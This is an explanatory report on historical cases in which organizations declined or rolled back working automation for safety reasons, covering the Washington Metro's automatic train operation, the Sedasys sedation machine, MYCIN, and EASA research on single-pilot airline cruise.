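# Historical cases of organizations refusing to deploy available automation on safety grounds

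## Background: automation, modes and what counts as a refusal

In 2009 a train on the Washington Metro's Red Line struck a stopped train, killing nine people and injuring 80. The student newspaper The GW Hatchet (2025) recounts that officials responded by switching off automatic driving, which Metro trains had been capable of since the system opened in 1976. Automatic driving did not return to the whole network until June 2025, even though federal investigators had determined that it did not cause the crash, according to the trade magazine Progressive Railroading.

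The Metro's decision was a *refusal*, meaning that an organization had automation that worked well enough for service and chose not to use it. *Automation* here means a machine or program taking over a task or decision from a person. *Automation*, a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 human-factors design standard, opens with nearly the same definition. Hospitals, airlines, armed forces, Wall Street firms and railways have refused automation for fear of accidents, and since 2019 AI companies have put comparable limits on their own models.

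Only an organization can refuse automation in the sense used here. The FAA standard uses the term "disuse" for an individual user ignoring or turning off a machine, and classes it with overreliance as inappropriate. An airline that forbids a function after weighing the risk may also be wrong, but its decision is a policy that other people can read, dispute and reverse.

### Degrees of automation

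Most refusals concern how much a machine may do on its own. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a ten-step scale for this in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. In the version that the FAA prints, the system offers no assistance at the first step. At the next three, it lists all the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At the fifth step it acts if the user approves, and at the sixth it acts unless the user vetoes the action within a limited time. At the top four steps it acts without waiting for the user, and these steps differ mainly in whether it informs the user afterwards.

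A highway lane change illustrates the scale. A car that only advises detects a slow truck ahead and lights a symbol for the left lane, but the driver steers. A car that acts after approval proposes the lane change and steers itself once the driver confirms. A car that acts unless stopped announces the change and makes it unless the driver objects. A car that acts alone changes lanes without needing anyone to watch it.

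Moving from approval to veto reverses what happens when the driver does nothing. The UN Economic Commission for Europe, which writes vehicle rules that many countries share, covers driver-assistance systems in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). If the car asks the driver to confirm a manoeuvre, the regulation forbids the car to start it without that confirmation. A distracted driver therefore stays in lane, whereas under a veto arrangement the car would change lanes without the driver having decided anything.

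Regulation 171 also mentions manoeuvres that the system initiates after giving the driver sufficient notice, but in 2024 the paragraph for their detailed requirements was marked only "Reserved". The rule-tracking service GlobalAutoRegs (2024) lists a proposal from December of that year, since adopted, to provide for these manoeuvres. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a UN working party endorsed overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation, with hands off the wheel on motorways and on it elsewhere. The responsible committee adopted a second series of amendments in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). In the same month, the UN's vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. UN News' *New global rules clear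 the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as arriving a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving.

Military writers use a different vocabulary for much the same distinctions. With a *human in the loop*, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a *human out of the loop*, a weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. US weapons policy uses these categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that a "fire and forget" missile, which homes in by itself, still counts as having a human in the loop because a person picked the target. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the underlying directive within 90 days, according to *Defining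 Autonomy* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

These labels describe how a system should work, but daily use can differ. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) classes some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous, on the ground that the supervision is too limited to matter. A common cause of the difference is *automation bias*, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla. McNeill presumably knew the limits of the company's Autopilot, but after testing it in 2016 he wrote that he had driven past his exits because he was deep in emails and calls.

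The introduction to Regulation 171 warns that drivers trust a better system more and so supervise it less. It also concedes that the car can monitor a driver's hands and eyes but cannot directly measure whether the driver is paying attention. ETSC objected to the 2026 changes on the same grounds. When an organization refuses full automation and keeps a person in the loop, the protection is likewise limited by that person's time, training and information.

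### Forms of refusal

*Withholding* means never putting an available function into service, and *rollback* means switching off or restricting one already in service. People arguing over a rollback can cite the function's service record, while those arguing over a withheld function have to rely on tests and forecasts. Rollback also requires people who can still do the job, so an organization that has let those skills decline may be unable to switch the automation off safely. The FAA standard rules out systems so dependent on automation, or on skills that automation has eroded, that users could no longer operate them by hand.

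*Mode restriction* leaves the automation installed but forbids its more automatic settings. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, both air-defense systems, show that what a system can do does not determine how an organization uses it. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems' settings and find them closely matched, ranging from manual identification of a radar track to automatic firing that a person can halt. Yet Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy's doctrine and training for Aegis favored decisions by sailors.

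Limits on place, user or task are narrower because they leave the automatic setting in use. Washington's Metro applied several such limits as it brought automatic driving back. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Red Blue Green and Yellow Line ATO Inspection* (2025) reports that the Red, Yellow and Green lines had permission for automatic operation and the Blue Line did not. Blue and Yellow trains share the tracks between Pentagon and King St-Old Town, so on that stretch operators had to drive Blue trains manually, while Yellow trains could run automatically. Operators on the permitted lines had to complete training and carry a sticker on their badges as proof. The whole network is now back in automatic operation, but the Metro does not use it in bad weather, during single tracking or when workers are on the tracks.

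A maker can refuse only certain uses of its technology. The AI company Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's request for "full, unrestricted access" to its models. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as giving the reason that frontier AI is not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Amodei accepted that such weapons may prove critical to national defense, so the objection was only to this use of AI at its present level of reliability.

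The forms overlap. The Metro's 2009 decision was a rollback because it came after the automation was in use, but it was also a mode restriction because the trains kept the ability to drive themselves.

### Four conditions for a case

Many machines go unused for mundane reasons. A case belongs in this study if the automation worked, someone wanted it, accident risk was a stated reason for refusing it, and the organization gave something up by refusing.

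A case counts as a refusal only if the automation worked. Otherwise the organization had no choice to make, and its restraint is no evidence of how it would treat a machine that did work. Here "worked" means that the machine could do the job in ordinary operation. Requiring perfection would exclude every case, because to fear accidents is to fear that the machine will sometimes fail. The Metro easily meets this standard, since the crash came 33 years after the system opened. Anthropic's limit is harder to classify. Amodei's stated reason was unreliability, which a skeptic could read as an admission that the product was unfit for the task anyway. The Pentagon's wish for unrestricted access is some evidence against that reading, but the Defense Department is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

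A refusal counts here only if someone wanted the automation, because otherwise the organization was under no pressure to deploy it. The demand may come from customers, from managers who want lower costs or from commanders who want speed. Existing collections of restraint cases apply a similar filter. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, for instance, looks for actors who gave up substantial value over harms that would not directly affect them. This report also includes refusals meant to prevent harm to the organization itself, such as a railway's refusal to adopt automation that might crash its own trains.

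The third condition separates safety from other reasons for not using a technology. According to Matthijs Maas's essay on technological restraint, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), people in England left mechanized sawmills unused for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. The sawmills did work that people had done by hand, but the case fails the third condition because the reason was legal. The safety reason must be *stated* so that readers can check it in a record, although an organization can cite safety while protecting jobs or budgets. The reason doesn't have to be correct, so the Metro case qualifies even though investigators found that automatic driving did not cause the crash.

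How much an organization gives up by refusing automation is the best available sign that it meant what it said, and gives some idea of how tempted it will be to reverse the decision. Mass Transit's *WMATA begins automatic train operation on entire rail system* (2025) reports the transit authority's calculation, after several months of service, that automatic operation cut end-to-end travel time on the Red Line by eight minutes. The authority also said that automatic driving saves money. Manual driving had presumably meant similarly longer trips and higher spending for years. The time savings on the other lines, one to three minutes, are harder to interpret because the authority raised train speeds there at about the same time.

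### Who refuses, and whether the limit is voluntary

The Metro's refusal came from an operator, the organization that runs the machine. Makers, professions and regulators also refuse, but they differ in how much they control. Anthropic can keep its own models out of a weapon, but it cannot stop the Pentagon from asking another supplier. A profession such as anesthesiology or airline piloting usually owns neither the machine nor the workplace, so it has to persuade the owners. A regulator can bind every company in its territory.

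A *voluntary limit* is one that no law or regulator requires and that the organization can end by itself. A *binding rule* is one that an outside body can enforce. Predicting how long a limit will last requires knowing which kind it is, but the two can look identical to outsiders. For example, the absence of self-initiated lane changes from a carmaker's European cars in 2024 was not evidence of the company's caution, because the approval rules had no detailed provisions for them.

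A limit can also start as voluntary and later come under outside control. Metro officials discontinued automatic driving in 2009, but by 2025 they needed the agreement of an outside body, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, to extend automatic driving. The commission gave its agreement for the Green and Yellow lines in a letter of May 20. Whether a limit is voluntary can also depend on rank. Navy doctrine binds the sailor at an Aegis console, but the Navy can rewrite its doctrine whenever it likes, so the limit is voluntary for the Navy as a whole. Binding rules can also expire, as the short-lived gap in Regulation 171 shows.

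### Two biases in the record

Refusals that last without controversy leave few documents. When a hospital never buys a device or a railway never enables a setting, no inquiry follows and journalists have little to report. The GW Hatchet reported the Metro's rule against automatic driving near track workers from a press release about the expansion of automatic driving. Maas thinks his long list of abandoned technologies is probably an undercount for this reason. He adds that later observers tend to assume an unbuilt technology was never viable and that its backers would otherwise have raced to build it. They may therefore fail to recognize a long-lasting refusal.

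Failed refusals, by contrast, are remembered for their accidents. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a ship with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a descending military one. The episode is a fair warning about trusting human judgment over a machine's. But Kahn and colleagues also note that the Navy has used Aegis successfully under its own rules, and years without incident produce no investigation to cite.

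Both biases make refusals seem rarer and more fragile than they were. The opposite danger is that someone looking for restraint will find it everywhere. Maas includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which were abandoned because of both risk concerns and costs, and a French hovertrain, which was abandoned because of conflicts of interest within the state elite. Only the aircraft might meet the third condition above. He also thinks AI lacks, or only weakly shares, several features that helped earlier restraint, such as a long development path with no profitable product along the way. Even a careful count of cases would give only a minimum for how often organizations refuse. It could not give the share of refusals that hold, because nobody knows how many quiet ones there were.

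## Establishing that safety was the reason: automated sedation and other medical cases

An organization that refuses a machine on safety grounds may have other reasons as well. Its members may be protecting their incomes or jobs, or they may fear lawsuits. Sometimes the organization would not have bought the machine anyway. The reason affects how long a refusal lasts. Good safety data should end a refusal based on accident risk but will do little to end one based on income. If the reason is weak demand, a lower price may be enough to end the refusal.

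Sedasys is a well-documented case in which all these motives were possible. The machine, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon Endo-Surgery, gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopy without an anesthesia specialist in the room. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected it in 2010 and approved it in 2013. Anesthesiologists lobbied against it for years, and in 2016 the company stopped selling it.

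### How Sedasys worked

Propofol takes effect and wears off within minutes, which suits a procedure that usually lasts 20 to 30 minutes. It can also stop a patient's breathing, and its label warns that only people trained in general anesthesia should give it. Gastroenterologists working without such a person therefore relied on slower drugs. *New machine could one day replace anesthesiologists* (Frankel, 2015) describes a doctor in Toledo, Ohio, who usually sedated patients with midazolam. The drug left them in a haze for the day, and they never remembered what the doctor told them in the recovery area.

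Sedasys linked an infusion pump to monitors for blood oxygen, breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and responsiveness. To check responsiveness, a recorded voice and a vibrating handset prompted the patient to squeeze a switch. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), a clinician entered a dose rate, and the machine calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight and delivered it over three minutes. It also capped the initial rate and enforced a three-minute wait between increases.

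When blood oxygen fell to 92%, the machine suspended the drug, then resumed it at a lower rate once the patient recovered. If the patient stopped breathing or blood oxygen fell further, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. It also increased the flow of supplemental oxygen automatically. An abnormal heart rate or blood pressure set off an alarm but did not change the dose, because the cause might be unrelated to the drug.

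Sedasys could lower the dose automatically, but only a person could raise it. It could not open a blocked airway or breathe for the patient. Staff could give an extra dose even during an alarm, after a warning. The only firm limit on staff was a 90-second wait between extra doses. In the main trial, they gave at least one extra dose in 77% of colonoscopies.

### The trial and the FDA's rejection

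Ethicon applied for approval in March 2008, and the FDA granted expedited review two weeks later. The main evidence was a trial of 1,000 patients at eight sites in 2007. Researchers randomly assigned patients to Sedasys or to the usual combination of a benzodiazepine, such as midazolam, and an opioid. In both groups a nurse without training in general anesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction. NEJM Clinician notes that the trial was industry-funded and open-label, meaning staff knew which treatment each patient received.

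The trial covered colonoscopy and upper endoscopy, in which the doctor passes the scope down the throat. Its main safety measure combined how often, how far and for how long a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90%. On this measure, 20 seconds at 85% would score roughly 100.

| Measure | Colonoscopy: Sedasys | Colonoscopy: usual drugs | Upper endoscopy: Sedasys | Upper endoscopy: usual drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
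| Mean oxygen-loss score | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Patients with low oxygen for over 15 seconds | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Patients with a breathing pause over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| Mean recovery time (minutes) | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Mean physician satisfaction (out of 100) | 92.4 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 77.0 |

The difference in oxygen loss was statistically significant for colonoscopy (p = 0.004) but not for upper endoscopy (p = 0.315). Two sites had much higher scores than the rest in both groups, but the colonoscopy result held when they were excluded. No Sedasys patient died or went to hospital, and the one patient who needed ventilation with a bag and mask was in the comparison group.

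In one result unfavorable to Sedasys, 12 of its 496 patients became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with five of the 504 patients in the comparison group. Five Sedasys patients and one comparison patient passed into general anesthesia. These counts are small enough that the difference could be due to chance, but they concern the danger that the propofol label warns about.

An FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 on May 28, 2009 in favor of approving Ethicon's Sedasys, with conditions that included special training and a team member whose only duty was to watch the patient and the machine. But the FDA's device center told Ethicon in February 2010 that it could not approve the system, and it formally denied approval that October. The FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011), a notice about the company's appeal, describes the dispute. The center called the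 episodes of deep sedation a "serious safety signal" and objected that no study had tested the proposed training. Ethicon replied that none of the five patients who passed into general anesthesia had stopped breathing or lost oxygen.

Ethicon had compared Sedasys with the sedation it would replace, but the center also wanted a comparison with propofol given by a specialist, as the drug's label required. According to The Hospitalist's *FDA Review of Propofol Administration Device in Limbo*, the agency wrote in its denial letter that it could not evaluate the machine's distinct risks without that comparison. The trial was therefore good evidence that Sedasys improved on what gastroenterology teams were already doing, but it did not show whether the machine matched an anesthesiologist.

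The trial was also too small to rule out rare but serious harm. None occurred among 496 patients, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 165, at 95% confidence. That rate would be far too high for a routine screening test in healthy people.

The FDA approved Sedasys on May 3, 2013, for healthy adults only, after Ethicon accepted two restrictions. Users had to complete a training program developed by an outside body, and an anesthesia professional had to be on site to respond to an emergency. The agency also specified what evidence could lead it to lift the second restriction. In a study of 866 patients, a single confirmed failure by staff to respond to an alarm would keep the requirement in place. A second study, of 7,430 patients, had to show with 99% confidence that specialists needed to rescue no more than 1 patient in 1,000.

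The FDA's conduct fits a safety motive well. The agency earned nothing from anesthesia, raised objections that more data could resolve, and changed its decision when the company accepted restrictions. Regulators also have an interest in avoiding blame, since the public is more likely to blame them for a death from an approved device than for the lost benefits of a blocked one. That could make an agency too cautious, but its caution would still be about preventing accidents.

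### The anesthesiologists' case and the charge of self-interest

The American Society of Anesthesiologists (2010) argued in a policy statement, since amended, that light sedation and general anesthesia form a continuum, and that people without anesthesia training may sedate a patient more deeply than they intend and then not know how to respond. *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the society's concerns about Sedasys, including a lack of safety data, limits on how the machine measured oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide, and its inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness.

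After the approval, the anesthesiologist Karen Sibert made a fuller case in *Sedasys for anesthesia* (2013), where she called the key problem a lack of skill in the room. If a patient's oxygen falls and the machine stops the drug, someone still has to keep the airway open until the patient recovers. Supplemental oxygen can also hide a blocked airway by delaying the fall in blood oxygen. And a scheduling error could put an unsuitable patient, such as one with sleep apnea or heart disease, with a team under pressure not to stop and call for help.

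The trial results address some of these concerns. Patients did drift into deep sedation, as the anesthesiologists predicted, but teams without a specialist managed them with less oxygen loss than occurred with the usual drugs. Sibert's question about who would keep the airway open applies to those drugs too. The worry about unsuitable patients is harder to dismiss. The trial excluded people with diagnosed sleep apnea or a body mass index of 35 or more, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if such a patient were sedated this way by mistake.

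Critics replied that anesthesiologists were protecting their income. RAND's *Use of Anesthesia Providers During Gastroenterology Procedures Has Increased Rapidly* (2012) estimates that US payments for anesthesia providers in outpatient gastroenterology procedures rose from $400 million in 2003 to $1.3 billion in 2009. Of the 2009 total, $1.1 billion was for low-risk patients, the group Sedasys was meant for. Frankel puts anesthesiologists' fees at up to $2,000 per procedure and the cost of using Sedasys at $150 to $200. Sibert wrote that the society was monitoring the machine's "future economic effect on the profession" as well as its clinical use.

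The safety case may still have been sincere. Anesthesiologists would have lobbied against Sedasys whether they feared for patients or for their fees, so the lobbying isn't evidence of either motive. Sibert's essay also reads as more than a defense of the profession's interests. In it, Sibert calls colleagues shortsighted for thinking they must personally provide all sedation, and accepts that severe harm might be rare if teams chose patients properly.

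Anesthesiologists were also divided. One of them, Randy Hickle, originated the concept, according to Becker's ASC's *Sedasys launches computer-assisted personalized sedation system*. Another, Talmage Egan, judged that the trial had shown the machine could safely produce moderate sedation. Supporters of Sedasys had financial interests too. Egan discloses consulting fees from Ethicon in *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)*, and by 2013 the trial's principal investigator was also a paid consultant to the company.

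### The recall and the sales record

The company launched Sedasys in the United States in October 2014, at the anesthesiologists' annual meeting. Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle, the first routine user, had started using the machine that September. Lin, La Selva and colleagues report that 2,677 patients there had colonoscopies with it in the first year. By May 2015, only four US hospitals were using Sedasys.

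That month the company began a Class 1 recall, the FDA's most serious category. The fault had nothing to do with sedation, so the recall does not prove that the anesthesiologists were right. According to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, a copy of the official record, disinfecting methods that were not in the instructions had degraded the control unit's plastic. RecallCheck's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* lists 14 units, which indicates how few machines were in use.

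Ethicon announced in March 2016 that it would leave the Sedasys business. Its spokesperson said the company was investing in products with higher growth, according to Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*. The parent company was restructuring its device division at the time and planned to cut about 3,000 jobs. A company insider said sales had fallen short of expectations, according to *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* in Becker's ASC.

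Several explanations for the poor sales stem from the machine's safety limits. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, cite its inability to deepen sedation by itself, a dosing schedule too slow for busy endoscopy units, and an approval limited to moderate sedation, which left patients and doctors dissatisfied. This dissatisfaction is hard to reconcile with the high satisfaction scores in the trial, though the limits may have mattered more in routine practice. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* also blames anesthesiologists' opposition and concludes that the machine was not financially worthwhile for most hospitals.

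The on-site requirement probably weakened the business case further, since hospitals had to keep a specialist available for a machine marketed as not needing one. Hospitals could also keep using anesthesia professionals. Healio's *Anesthesia services in GI procedures increasing, often in low-risk patients* (2016) reports that their use for these procedures kept growing between 2010 and 2013.

Some hospitals did want Sedasys. In Toledo, where anesthesiologists were in short supply, patients were ready to leave 15 minutes after a colonoscopy. An administrator there expected to fit in two or three more procedures a day in each room, on top of the existing 15.

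Sedasys is therefore only partly a case of refusal on safety grounds, and that refusal came from the regulator rather than from doctors. Fear of accidents explains the delay of just over three years between the FDA's first rejection and its approval, as well as the restrictions that made the product less attractive. But sales ended for commercial reasons, and there is no sign that hospitals gave up the machine because it had harmed patients.

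### MYCIN

People often blame professional resistance for keeping MYCIN, another medical program, out of use. Researchers at Stanford University built it in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. A doctor entered answers to questions about the patient, and the program applied several hundred if-then rules to propose a treatment.

Poor performance did not keep MYCIN out of clinical use. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu and colleagues (1979) gave ten meningitis cases to MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists and several less experienced prescribers. Eight outside experts rated the treatments without knowing which came from the program. They judged 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the individual faculty members.

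MYCIN still never entered clinical use. Peter Jackson's textbook *Introduction to Expert Systems* gives practical reasons: the program covered only a fraction of infectious diseases, it needed more computing power than most hospitals could afford, and doctors disliked typing at a terminal. Later accounts often add uncertainty about who would be liable for a bad recommendation. Liability is hard to separate from safety, because a hospital that fears a lawsuit usually also fears the injury that would cause it. But the practical obstacles alone were enough to keep MYCIN out of use. Because hospitals could not easily run the program, it fails the first condition for a refusal, however well it did in evaluations.

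### Autonomous clinical AI in 2026

Some clinical AI now works without a clinician, within narrow limits. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR (later renamed LumineticsCore), which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. In the trial behind the authorization, it detected 87% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it (Abràmoff et al., 2018). The maker carries malpractice insurance for the system, which weakens liability as a reason to refuse it. Most other image-reading software on the US market still assists a clinician, who makes the decision.

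In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI can renew existing prescriptions under a waiver of state rules. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and after that the system can renew drugs in that class by itself.

The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, responded that AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients and physicians. The objection raises the same difficulty as the one to Sedasys, because the people warning about the risk also do the work that the machine would take over. Renewing a prescription is simpler than sedation, though, and there is usually more time to correct an error.

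### Evidence that separates safety from other motives

Documents from before the decision are useful because their writers could not have shaped them to fit it. Anesthesiologists did not invent their concern about propofol to stop Sedasys, since the concern predates the machine's application by more than two years. *FDA Upholds ASA Stance on Safe Use of Propofol* (2010), from the American Society of Anesthesiologists, recounts that in 2005 gastroenterologists were asking the FDA to remove the warning from the drug's label and the society opposed them. The FDA kept the warning and rejected the argument about cost.

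Old documents are weaker evidence that safety was the reason when the financial interest is just as old. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *ASA Testifies Before FDA on Safe Use of Propofol* (2005) names three witnesses who defended the warning, and one of them ran a company that supplied anesthesia services. Payments for those services were already rising. Internal papers would be better evidence than public testimony, especially if they described particular accidents or recorded what the organization expected to lose.

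Opposing automation is stronger evidence of a safety motive when it requires a sacrifice. By opposing Sedasys, anesthesiologists gave up very little and kept a growing source of income. The Washington Metro, by contrast, accepted slower trips and higher costs when it switched off automatic driving. An observer can therefore infer a safety motive from the Metro's behavior, but needs other evidence for the anesthesiologists. The comparison does not prove that the Metro was sincere or that the anesthesiologists were not.

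Whether the refuser accepted a safer version can also help show its motive. The society eventually worked with a restricted Sedasys. It issued guidance for departments adopting such machines, according to Becker's ASC's *ASA Releases Guidance on Sedation Using SEDASYS System*, and held a session at its 2013 meeting on integrating the machine safely. But Frankel reports that the anesthesiologists dropped their outright opposition only as approval became likely, and then pushed for restrictive guidelines. The main restriction, requiring a specialist on site, both protected patients and preserved a role for the profession, so the society's acceptance of the restricted machine does not show which mattered more.

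A better test of whether safety was the reason is whether the refuser accepts a safer version that no longer needs them. If the FDA's two follow-up studies had succeeded, the agency could have dropped the on-site requirement, and the society would have had to decide whether to accept the evidence. Sedasys left the market before that happened. Utah's threshold of 250 renewals creates a similar test for doctors, and pilots' unions would face one if data showed that a single pilot was as safe as two.

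## Setting the safety standard and gathering evidence: airline cockpits and the Space Shuttle

After aircraft manufacturers raised the question, European regulators studied whether one pilot can be as safe as two, at least during cruise, the long level stretch in the middle of a flight. On the longest routes, airlines now carry three or four pilots, who take turns sleeping while two stay at the controls. Under the manufacturers' plan, called *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would fly alone in cruise while the other slept, so two pilots could cover some flights that now need more. A later step, *single-pilot operations*, would put only one pilot on board for the whole flight.

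EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, managed a research project on both ideas. The project ended in 2025 and could not show that one pilot flying alone in cruise is as safe as two. NASA faced a comparable decision with the Space Shuttle, which carried an automatic landing system for 30 years but never used it all the way to the runway. The two organizations dealt very differently with the lack of evidence.

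### What cockpit automation can already do

In cruise, an airliner's autopilot and automatic throttle hold the route, height and speed while the pilots watch the systems and talk to air traffic control. Some aircraft can also respond to emergencies. *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) describes Airbus systems that start an emergency descent when the cabin loses pressure and that steer away from a converging aircraft. In small aircraft, Garmin's Autoland can choose an airport, fly there and land if the pilot stops responding. It landed a twin-engine turboprop near Denver in December 2025 after the cabin lost pressure. The pilots were conscious but chose to leave it on.

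Automation is worse at detecting that a pilot needs help. Boeing offers a monitor that displays a message when nobody has touched certain switches for a set time, but in cruise an alert pilot may have nothing to press for long periods. Airbus worked on a similar device in the early 2000s. A trial on 28 flights suggested that the device would also need something like eye tracking to detect fatigue reliably.

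If an engine catches fire, a pilot flying alone also has nobody to check that they are shutting down the burning engine and not the healthy one. Roelen and colleagues conclude that an aircraft approved for one pilot in cruise would have to handle an engine fire entirely by itself, in case that pilot was unconscious.

### Equivalent level of safety

EASA required an *equivalent level of safety*, meaning that a new way of operating must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Unlike an absolute limit, such as a maximum number of accidents per million flights, this comparison spares the regulator from deciding how many deaths are acceptable. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the change, so missing data count against the new system.

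Whether a system is judged safe enough depends on what it is compared with, as the dispute over the Sedasys trial showed. EASA compared cruise flight with one pilot at the controls to two-pilot airline flying, which is already extremely safe.

Today, one pilot is sometimes asleep or away from the controls. European rules allow *controlled rest*, in which one pilot naps for up to 45 minutes and then has 20 minutes to recover before taking control. Pilots also leave the cockpit to use the toilet. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, therefore treat some hazards of the new plan as existing hazards that last longer. The rest period they studied lasts 150 minutes, including time to wake, recover and hear a briefing, and the pilot may spend it outside the cockpit.

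### How the study worked

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the research, with the German Aerospace Center among its partners. For each of 25 scenarios, from a routine radio call to a hijacking, the team asked what the second pilot contributes and what might replace it. The team drew on published research, interviews with industry, a survey of European pilots with 6,300 usable responses, and two simulator experiments.

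Manufacturers told Zon and Roelen that future aircraft would have new systems to support a lone pilot, but did not provide the details. The researchers could therefore assess only existing cockpits and general descriptions of the planned ones. A negative result on that basis means that nobody has shown the plan to be safe enough, which is different from proving it dangerous.

### A worked example: the pilot who stops functioning

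A pilot can collapse suddenly, but can also become drowsy, confused or ill while still appearing to fly the aircraft. Today the other pilot is expected to notice. Roelen and colleagues cite a 1971 simulation in which other crew members took an average of 90 seconds to detect this subtle incapacitation, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. A monitoring system would have to do about as well to meet the equivalence test.

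Roelen and colleagues also apply an absolute limit from the rules for certifying large aircraft. They class a failure to detect incapacitation as "major", so it may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The more often pilots become incapacitated, the better a monitor must be to stay within that limit, and the report's figures for how often this happens vary widely. The table converts them into the chance that a pilot becomes incapacitated during 150 minutes alone. Its last column shows how many cases a monitor could miss if the limit applies to incapacitation that nobody detects.

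| Event | Average interval (flight hours) | Chance in 150 minutes | Share a monitor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical incapacitation, published estimate | 2.2 million | 1 in 890,000 | All |
| Pilot takes over from a totally incapacitated colleague, survey | 10,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Pilot takes over from a subtly incapacitated colleague, survey | 1,667 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 60 |
| Pilot notices subtle incapacitation in a colleague, survey | 435 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 230 |

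By the published estimate, medical incapacitation is so rare that an aircraft with no monitor could meet the absolute limit. The equivalence test is much stricter for these rare events, and the aircraft would fail it because a colleague would have noticed the incapacitation. For subtle incapacitation, even the absolute limit is hard to meet.

The survey figures are probably too high. Respondents chose to take part and were recalling whole careers, and the questionnaire did not define subtle incapacitation. A few extreme answers also raise the averages, including one that implied noticing a case about every four hours. The survey's rate of total incapacitation is more than 200 times the published medical estimate, perhaps because some pilots counted colleagues who had fallen asleep. Fatigue was the most common type of incapacitation respondents described, appearing in 1,619 of 4,161 usable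 answers. But even if the true rate of subtle cases were a tenth of the survey's, a monitor would still have to catch at least about 22 of every 23 cases that colleagues now notice.

No single instrument comes close to detecting every kind of incapacitation. Roelen and colleagues explain that sensitive settings produce false alarms, while less sensitive ones sound the alarm too late. A false alarm would wake the resting pilot unnecessarily. Sunglasses and changing light can confuse eye trackers, and European privacy law may prevent airlines from monitoring pilots' vital signs. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but the pilot might collapse just after a check, and some cargo flights have no cabin crew.

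Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, cite US records from the 1980s to show the value of a second pilot who can take over. In 51 cases of incapacitation on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely every time. There were also 32 cases on charter and similar flights, with 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. These figures come from accident data, which would probably miss many lone pilots who fell ill but landed safely, so they exaggerate the contrast. They are also more relevant to the plan for one pilot throughout the flight than to the plan for one pilot during cruise, when a second pilot is on board but asleep.

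### Waking up and working alone

People are often groggy after waking, and Zon and Roelen cite evidence that this *sleep inertia* can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. But if an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness in which to put on an oxygen mask. Zon and Roelen could not establish that a sleeping pilot would wake, understand the alarm and put on the mask in time.

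Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia"*, used an Airbus A320 simulator to test waking a resting pilot. In each of the five crews, the captain flew while the first officer rested. Two first officers rested for the full period. In the other three crews, the captain learned after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed and had to wake the first officer. An engine fire followed three minutes later. The two crews with full rest periods faced the same two problems after the first officer had been back on duty for more than half an hour.

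Both groups took about a minute to press the fire button. The interrupted crews took longer to clear the fire warning, an average of 6.1 minutes compared with 2.3, but one slow crew caused much of that difference, and clearing the warning is not urgent. One first officer who had just been woken did not feel fit to act, so the captain did both jobs.

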